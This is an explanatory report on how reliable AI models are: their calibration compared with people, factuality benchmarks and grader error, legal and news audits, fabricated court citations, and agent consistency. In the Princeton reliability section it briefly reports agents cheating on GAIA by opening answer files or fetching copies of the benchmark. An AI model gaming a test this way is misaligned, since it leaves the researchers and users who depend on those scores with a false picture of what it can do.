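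### Before and after an attempt

People can learn how good they are at a task by trying it. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots in five studies, two of them about future events. In the other three, participants did a short practice round with feedback, predicted how many of the remaining questions they would get right, answered them without feedback, then estimated how many they had got right.

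The best-known result comes from a game in which participants had to identify 20 rough sketches and estimate their own scores before and after playing. The average error in 164 people's estimates fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would identify 10 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.

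Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary, that only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations. The other two studies, which used factual questions, don't support such a clear contrast. One had 22 trivia questions whose answers were hard to look up. The other had 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether its women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's. Every question had two options. The last two columns show the average size of the error rather than the average estimate, so one person's overestimate can't cancel out another's underestimate.

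| | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trivia (22 questions)* | | | | | |
| 110 people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| *University (30 questions)* | | | | | |
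| 110 people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

In the trivia study, people revised their estimates in the wrong direction and ended up believing they had got fewer than 11 right, the score expected from tossing a coin. Their improvement in the university study was only marginally significant. Claude Haiku's errors shrank in both studies, and Claude Sonnet's shrank in one. The claim that people learn from an attempt and models don't therefore rests mainly on the sketch study, which tested ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

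*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), the closest repeat on newer models, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kale asked each model how likely it was to answer a question correctly, then asked again after showing the model its own answer. On trivia, neither model's expected calibration error (ECE) changed much (about 0.19 for GPT-5.4 and between 0.07 and 0.08 for Claude). In mathematics, both models improved after answering, and Claude's discrimination rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.79. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's ECE improved from 0.48 to 0.29, but Claude's worsened from 0.34 to 0.47.

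So newer models can benefit from an attempt, but not reliably. Kale limited replies to 450 tokens, a few hundred words at most, which may have cut some longer solutions short. Unlike Cash and colleagues, Kale asked about single questions rather than a total and had no human group. Nobody seems to have compared current models with people in the way Cash and colleagues did.

Kale also found that, among 200 wrong answers, confidence was highest for those containing invented facts, averaging 84% before answering and 76% afterwards. Both models also did much worse on Marathi-language questions about local news from Maharashtra, in western India, with an ECE before answering of 0.42 for GPT-5.4 and 0.38 for Claude. Translating the ordinary trivia into Marathi made little difference to GPT-5.4 and only a moderate one to Claude, so the language was probably not the main problem. Results on popular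 English trivia may make models' confidence look more trustworthy than it is on obscure subjects.

None of these models were told how they had done on the questions that counted. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models feedback in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, and chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting every job would therefore earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the jobs and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude mostly just became more cautious. It didn't get better at telling which jobs it could do, and its stated chances of success were still too high.

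### Newer models and people

ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, covers several generations of models and includes a person. Its 200 private questions each have four options and are split equally among spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

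Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and the volunteer scored 0.105. This is effectively a tie, because the two models' scores varied by more than 0.002 from run to run. But a Brier score also depends on accuracy. A participant with accuracy A who stated A as their confidence on every question would score A(1 − A). Subtracting the participant's actual Brier score from this shows how much they gained by varying their confidence from question to question. The difference equals resolution minus calibration error.

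| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating own accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.041 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5, standard setting | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
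| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

The volunteer's gain was larger than any of the 15 models' gains. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched the volunteer's Brier score largely by getting more questions right. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, had the same accuracy as the volunteer but a worse Brier score (0.133).

The volunteer, however, had the important advantage of internet access. A person can search for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, and should be nearly certain if the search succeeds and about 25% confident if it fails. Judging one's own answers this way is much easier than relying on memory, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe no search tool for the models. But the volunteer had only a minute per question, which may have cut off searches and calculations they could have finished. The result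 shows that at least one person with these tools could keep up with the best models of early 2026, but not whether that person was typical or how people would do from memory.

The comparison between model generations is more reliable because all the models answered the same questions under the same conditions. The gain nearly tripled from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.6, so the better Brier score came from better confidence estimates as well as more correct answers. Claude Sonnet improved in the same way. Barkan and colleagues found a similar pattern among Claude models predicting their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Overconfidence fell and discrimination rose with general ability, but there was no such trend among GPT or Llama models. Newer models do not always score better, even within one company. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, was among the newest in ConfidenceBench and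 had by far the worst score.

Comparisons of how well people and models tell their right answers from their wrong ones are less reliable. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) tested eight models and 69 people and found a correlation between confidence and correctness of about 0.2 for people and between 0.12 and 0.55 for models. Most of the models scored higher than people, but the human figure combines 125 answers from many people, which can lower the correlation. Suppose a bold person always says 80% or 90% and a cautious one always says 50% or 60%. Even if each gives the higher figure only to right answers, the bold person's wrong answers will carry more confidence than the cautious person's right ones. A single model's figure doesn't have this problem. The participants may also not be typical, since nearly all had degrees and 88% used AI daily.

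Cash and colleagues calculated discrimination in two ways. In the university study, combining all the answers gave people and Claude Sonnet the same score, 0.52, but averaging the figures for each person and each run of the model put people ahead, 0.57 to 0.53. In the trivia study, Claude Sonnet was ahead by either method.

Marking errors can also make a speaker look overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated 100% confidence in its answers to 11 of Oliveira's 12 factual questions and 95% in the other, but the official marking counted only eight as right. One answer marked wrong named the correct winners of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics but included a middle initial missing from the answer key. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) rechecked the marking of 100 trivia questions and found that four of DeepSeek Flash's right answers and three of Claude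 Sonnet 5's had been marked wrong.

The best-supported comparison with people is on estimating one's own total score. In both factual studies by Cash and colleagues, Claude Sonnet's average error was well below people's, both before and after the task. The 100 runs of each model are less independent than 100 people would be, but the differences are too large for that to explain. Yet GPT-4o was no better than people on the trivia and worse on the university questions, so this was a strength of particular models. The participants were ordinary online volunteers, and Cash and colleagues point out that their studies compared average people with some of the best models. It is still unknown how experts would compare in their own subjects, or how the leading models of late 2026 would compare with either experts or ordinary people.

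## Long answers, summaries and cited sources

Chatbot replies are usually longer than the single name or date that AA-Omniscience asks for. A summary of a contract may contain dozens of factual claims, and someone who acts on it needs all the important ones to be right. If each of 20 claims has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is free of error is

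0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So a third of such answers contain at least one mistake. For 95% of them to contain no mistakes, each claim would need a 99.7% chance of being right.

Real errors probably cluster, which leaves more answers free of mistakes than if the errors were spread randomly. Suppose one answer in ten relies on the wrong web page and gets four of its 20 claims wrong, while the other nine have no errors. If each answer makes 20 claims, 98% of the claims are right and 90% of the answers are free of error. So you can't tell from the share of wrong claims alone how many answers contain a mistake.

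Search makes a model less dependent on memory, but the model can still pick a bad page or misreport a good one. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cited the paper behind SimpleQA and wrote that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The citation details were correct, but the paper says that the answers should *not* change over time. A reader who followed the link would find a real paper on the right subject and might well check no further.

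### Splitting an answer into claims

Researchers usually check long answers one claim at a time. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, describe the three steps of VeriScore, a common version of the method:

1. A language model extracts the checkable claims from the answer.
2. A search engine looks for evidence about each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

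Let T be the number of claims, S the number that the evidence supports, and K the number of correct claims expected in a good answer. Then

precision = S / T

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score includes recall so that a model can't do well by writing one safe sentence, but this can also favour answers with more errors. With K set at 20, an answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.60, while one with 24 out of 30 scores 0.89, despite having six unsupported claims instead of one.

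The method also rewards padding. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that a claim earns credit if the evidence supports it, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the models that gave long answers. The researchers also trained one small open model with five published methods for making answers more factual, and found almost no significant improvement. Changing the evidence source, the value of K or the grading model affected the scores more than any of the training methods did.

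The first step, extracting claims, seems to be the most dependable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand. Only one misstated the original answer, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. Finding evidence is harder. SAFE, an older checking system, reads only the short extracts search engines display, so it can miss support in a table or deep inside a PDF. Fan and colleagues' system opens the cited pages and papers, and makes up to five search attempts, stopping early if a model judges the evidence sufficient.

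Checking individual claims also suggests a better remedy than abstaining from the whole answer, which discards correct claims along with wrong ones. Luo and colleagues trained small open models to rate the reliability of each step in their reasoning and omit weak material from the final answer. Qwen3-8B's average score on five tests rose from 65.6 to 70.6, while training the same model to abstain cut it to 30.2. But VeriScore gives an answer with no supported claims a zero, which makes caution look worse than it might be for a user.

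### Errors made by the grader

A model usually makes the final decision on each claim, so its agreement with people matters. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. The researchers then compared automatic graders with the labels the postgraduates had agreed on.

| Agreement between | Is the cited source real and correctly described? | Does it support the claim? |
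|---|---|---|
| The two people | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| People and Fan and colleagues' grader | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| People and SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The automatic graders are good at spotting invented sources but less good at spotting misreported ones. Some of the disagreement between graders and people is about how strict to be. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Two people working on the same audit agreed on only 87.8% of 49 claims.

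Grading a whole answer is harder still. The Grounding part of Google DeepMind's FACTS tests gives a model a document and a request, and the answer fails if even one claim goes beyond the document. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do the grading. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared both graders with human ratings of 320 answers. People had accepted about 79% of the answers. The published figures imply that GPT-5 caught about two thirds of the bad answers but also rejected 27% of the good ones, while Gemini caught about half and rejected 17%. GPT-5 agreed with people 72% of the time and Gemini 76%, whereas a grader that accepted every answer would have agreed about 79% of the time. Such a grader would catch no bad answers, however, and Cheng and colleagues chose these two with a measure that gives good and bad answers equal weight.

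The better models get, the more these mistakes matter. If e is the true share of wrong claims, m the share of wrong claims that the grader misses, and f the share of right claims that it rejects, then

measured error rate = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f

If a grader misses 20% of wrong claims and rejects 5% of right ones, and 30% of a model's claims are wrong, it will report an error rate of 27.5%, which is close to the true rate. If only 2% of the claims are wrong, the same grader will report 6.5%, and three quarters of the claims it rejects will be right. Progress on such a test could appear to stall because most of the remaining reported errors are the grader's own mistakes.

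### Answering from documents and the web

FACTS has three parts besides Grounding. Parametric tests recall, Multimodal uses questions about images, and in Search every model has the same search engine. To answer one Search question, a model must identify three Olympic boxers and add up their birth years. The scores below are percentages of answers judged accurate in December 2025, so they predate the leading models of late 2026.

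| | Grounding | Search | Parametric | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 | 63.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 55.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 62.4 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 | 39.2 |

A model can improve at finding facts without improving at sticking to a document. Google DeepMind highlighted a 55% drop in errors on Search from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but the newer model scored five points lower on Grounding. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on every test.

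If the Grounding graders reject good answers as often as they did in the comparison with people, even a perfect model would score only about 78 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 74.2. Multimodal scores are low partly because the grading is strict. One answer included all four essential facts about a mural but failed because it got the colour and position of the artist's name wrong.

Cheng and colleagues' graders also treat an answer as inaccurate if it is too vague to do what the user asked. For example, if a user asks for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, a reply that wind is clean but has some challenges would fail, even if it is faithful to the source document.

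HalluHard tests how factually reliable models are over a conversation. It starts with 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and another model plays the user and asks follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, and a claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Even the best set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, failed on about 30% of claims, compared with about 60% without search. Errors became more common in later turns, as models built on their earlier mistakes. Letting models reason before answering helped, but more reasoning didn't always help further.

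A claim that fails in HalluHard may still be true, since a model can state a fact correctly but cite the wrong page. HalluHard's questions also favour obscure material. On LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented topics, Fan and colleagues cite an error rate of around 1% for GPT-5 models, even without search. If each answer made 20 independent claims, 82% of answers would be free of error at a 1% error rate, and fewer than one in a thousand at a 30% rate. The 1% and 30% rates describe models of roughly the same period, so an error rate for long answers depends mostly on what people ask.

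Neither FACTS nor HalluHard has a human baseline. People wrote or checked questions and labelled answers, but nobody measured how well a person with a search engine and the same instructions would do. Medical authors misreport about 17% of their citations, but they write about subjects they know, so that figure can't serve as the baseline.

### Legal work with a penalty for confabulation

Professional documents can fail because of what they leave out as well as what they get wrong. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) of Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, describe its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), in which a task counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion. LawNext describes one task with 57 criteria, based on a fictional $458 million takeover. The agent has to read eight major contracts and other papers, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and draft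 a memo for the board.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. Version 1.1 also checks every document against the source files. A task scores zero if the work contains a material confabulation, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, even if the work meets every criterion. Three models grade the work, and the score is the average share of them that mark every criterion as met. The table shows results from early December 2026, with each model at its highest setting.

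| | Criteria met | Material confabulations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

The gap between 94.4% and 20.8% again arises because a long answer has many chances to fail. With 57 independent criteria, a model that meets each one 94.4% of the time would meet them all in about 4% of tasks. The actual score is higher, presumably because failures cluster and many tasks have fewer criteria.

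Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta, met the largest share of criteria of any model in the top 15, but it averaged more than one material confabulation per task. Without the new check, it would have looked like one of the most reliable models. OpenAI's models in the top 15 averaged only 0.03 to 0.09 material confabulations per task, or roughly four to 11 across all 120 tasks, so nearly all their failures came from unmet criteria. Two months after GPT-6 Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher because its work was more complete, not because it confabulated less.

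At least on this test, some models have nearly stopped inventing things when given the documents. The graders include GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, though Artificial Analysis found little sign that graders favoured their own company's work. The leaderboard lists no lawyers, and a good lawyer working alone might also miss one criterion out of 57, so a score of 20.8% doesn't show that the best model is far behind lawyers.

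### Audits of news answers

Outside bodies have also tested chatbots on news, where facts change quickly and false claims circulate. The largest audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of the answers, according to the EBU (2025) press release. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing.

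An earlier BBC study found more problems, but the EBU warns that its own results, which come from many broadcasters, are not directly comparable with the BBC's. The EBU does not appear to have repeated the audit in 2026, so its figures describe the assistants of 2025. It also didn't have journalists answer the same questions, so it offers no direct comparison with people. People quoted in newspaper stories find at least one factual error in about half of those stories, but that count includes small errors, so the figure doesn't show that the assistants were more accurate than newspapers.

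In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a test of AI models that focused on false claims. For each claim they were checking, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question shortly before publishing their own article, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, several models accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real.

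Publishing a fact check often helped, because the models could then find it. But six of the 39 errors came after publication. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then said that Mamdani was not the mayor.

The companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the API, which is meant for software developers, and so had not tested ChatGPT as consumers use it. It also objected that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

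These are fair objections to treating the test as a measure of the consumer products. But Google's retest is weak evidence that those products would have done better, because by then Full Fact's articles were online for Gemini to find. And one of the three Gemini models, 3.1 Pro, was from Google's newest generation at the time.

A bigger limitation is that Full Fact doesn't report how many answers it collected. 39 errors would be about 8% of 500 answers, but about 2% of 2,000. Many of the 39 entries also cover several models, so the number of wrong answers was higher. The test shows that chatbots can be badly wrong about breaking news, but not how often.

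### Invented citations in court

The best-documented harm comes from court filings. In 2023 a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Experienced lawyers can make the same mistake. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court, apparently after an AI answer appeared during an internet search.

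Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, cited its 1,240 American entries as evidence of a "rapid acceleration of errors". But a running total can only go up, and even the number of new cases per month isn't an error rate. It is the product of four things:

new cases = filings × share written with AI × share of those with a confabulation × share of those that someone detects and records

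If the share written with AI doubles and the share of those with a confabulation falls by a third, the number of new cases still rises by a third, even though the tools have become more reliable. AI use has been rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

More recently, the number of new cases has fallen. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November, bringing the total to 2,334. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If lawyers and litigants used AI at least as much as before, and the number of filings held steady, then either confabulations became rarer or people caught and recorded fewer of them.

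Both may be true. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes fake cases and fake quotations from subtler misstatements of real cases, which are harder to spot. A reader can catch a made-up case by searching for its name, but has to read the judgment to find a misstatement. In February 2026, an American appeals court said the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law, according to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026). The counts for the most recent quarters may also rise as Charlotin finds more cases.

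Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database also doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones. People representing themselves account for 64% of its entries and lawyers for 18%, but Lee warns that this doesn't show who makes errors more often, since nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI.

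Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in references to nonexistent works after language models came into wide use. A conservative estimate is 146,932 such references in 2025 alone. Dividing these counts by the total number of references gives an error rate for the scientific literature, but not for the models, because the rate would rise if more authors used AI, even if the models stayed the same.

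Measuring the tools themselves requires a fixed set of questions. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* quotes an early test of this kind, in which two legal research products gave false or misleading answers to more than one query in six, and another product did so for one in three. Putting the same queries to the current versions would show whether the tools have improved, and putting them to lawyers working without AI would show how the tools compare with people.

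## Repeating a success and noticing a failure

A legal research tool that is right 90% of the time may still answer the same query differently on different days, and it may give wrong answers without any sign that they are wrong. Average accuracy doesn't measure either problem. Both matter most when a model works as an agent and nobody checks each step.

### One success or five

Suppose a model attempts a task k times, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. Then

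chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance that every attempt succeeds = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all of them. If a model has a 90% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, its pass@k is 99.999% and its pass^k is 59%. The same model can therefore look almost perfect or quite poor, depending on which measure is used.

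In practice, some tasks are harder than others for a given model, which changes the result a lot. Two hypothetical models, Erratic and Steady, both average 90% accuracy. Erratic has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Steady always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth.

| | One try | At least once in five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
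| Steady | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish Erratic from Steady. Which is better depends on whether anyone can recognise a good result. If a computer can check the work, as it can with a formal proof, Erratic is better because it can try again. For refund decisions that nobody reviews, Steady is better because its owner can find out which cases it gets wrong and give those to someone else.

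*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows a distinction from psychological testing between two kinds of repetition, running the same prompt again and running versions of it that differ only in irrelevant details. The second is closer to everyday use because customers rarely phrase a request in exactly the same words.

Current models still differ in how often they repeat a success. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one type in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them all three times. After a single run, the statistical uncertainty in the two scores was too large to separate the models clearly. The researchers also repeated two comparisons between older and newer versions of a model about a day later, and only one of the differences held up. Any benchmark table built from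 single runs may therefore show differences that would not hold up if the tests were repeated.

### Four dimensions of reliability

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues is the broadest attempt to measure these properties. Its final version tests 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

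They divided reliability into four dimensions and measured it in twelve ways.

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Over five runs, whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar resources |
| Robustness | Whether it still succeeds when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the instructions are reworded |
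| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score of its stated confidence |
| Safety | How often it breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do |

For a task that succeeds in a share p of the five runs, the consistency of the outcome is

(2p − 1)²

Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score measures how consistently a result repeats, whether good or bad. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to anything short of a unanimous result. The new one gives slightly high scores. If success depended on a coin toss, five runs would average 0.2 rather than 0, since a few tosses often agree by luck.

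As in the earlier version, reliability lagged behind accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had completed in another run. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task.

In the robustness tests, most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the data format. Oddly, some did noticeably worse after a harmless rewording, the equivalent of a customer asking to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

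Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Calibration can improve even when discrimination doesn't, if accuracy rises closer to stated confidence. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its tasks and always states 90% confidence, and its successor succeeds on 80% and always states 85%. The calibration error drops from 40 points to 5, but neither agent's stated confidence helps identify which tasks it failed.

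Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online companion, has a real case that looks a bit like this. Its most accurate agent succeeded 80% of the time but had a discrimination of 0.54, close to chance. (The true figure could be higher if the tracker, like the paper, gives no credit for ties.)

In late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All three were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker had no results for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable, so the finding of slow progress may not hold for the current leading models.

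The update also blocked three ways for agents to cheat on GAIA: opening a file that contained the answers, learning the benchmark's name from a file path, and visiting websites that host copies of the benchmark. Princeton found many cases of agents going straight to such a copy, so older GAIA scores from this set-up are somewhat suspect.

### Is the overall index a fair summary?

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy rests partly on a single index, the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The tracker's highest- and lowest-ranked agents show what raises or lowers this index.

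| | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Lowest-ranked | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Rabanser and colleagues sensibly leave safety out of the average and report it separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still score well.

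The weights are harder to defend. Getting the same outcome each time is only a third of the consistency score, and so a ninth of the index. The agent's choice and order of actions count for another ninth, and the steadiness of its costs counts for the same amount. These last two matter to an auditor or an accountant, but a customer waiting for a refund mostly cares about the outcome. Discrimination has no weight of its own, because the predictability score is one minus the Brier score.

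The Brier score also makes the index depend on accuracy, though the index is supposed to be independent of it. An agent that always claims to be 100% sure has a predictability score equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, its index rises by 0.1, even though its confidence is as uninformative as before. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the two agents in the table.

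This would tend to make progress in reliability look faster than it is. Robustness makes it look slower, because all 15 agents score between 0.84 and 0.99 on it, which has left a third of the index little room to rise. The index also starts high, so its curve looks flat next to the one for accuracy. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest, the failure rate falls by 70%, and the index's distance from a perfect score falls by 58%. This difference is much smaller than it looks from the raw numbers.

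So the index is not a very good summary. The separate measures are better evidence, and they show real weaknesses however one averages them. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, and the lowest-ranked agent gets 0.80 largely by failing every time. Discrimination is never above 0.75.

*New Paper*, a summary for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, lists some reasons they could be wrong. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but that isn't necessarily slow, and a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect a straight line, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

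They also concede that very high accuracy would make the other properties matter less, but they say unsupervised high-stakes work would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of tasks, just as it grows with the number of claims in a long answer. The chance of completing 100 independent tasks without a mistake is 37% at 99% accuracy and 90% at 99.9%.

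The study did not test any people, so it does not show how agents compare with them. Airline staff would surely not handle five identical requests the same way every time either.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

A newer test does include the leading models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions from Google that are meant to be easy for people. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers.

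The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% of families. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%. All five leaders solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough, so they were able to solve them, but not consistently.

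Astra's result is better than it may look. If its errors fell at random, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

Instead it passed 92% of families, so its errors must cluster. An error rate of 2.2% means an average of 0.35 wrong answers per family of 16. If they all fall in the 7.6% of families that it fails, those families average between four and five wrong answers each. Astra is therefore much closer to Steady than to Erratic in the earlier example, and a user could learn to be careful with certain kinds of question.

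Those are mostly questions about pictures. According to the counts in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include an image. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with these errors than with text.

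The failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had trouble with, which would have excluded most simple questions. Each original question had to produce at least one error in four attempts by at least one of five models from the spring of 2026. The error also had to look absurd to a person, the sort of mistake that spreads on social media.

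### Would people pass?

People answered the original questions, but there is no sign that they faced the same consistency test. Faisal reports that four raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, and that at least three of the four answered each original question in the final set correctly. If the average covers that set, about 37% of the questions had one wrong answer out of four.

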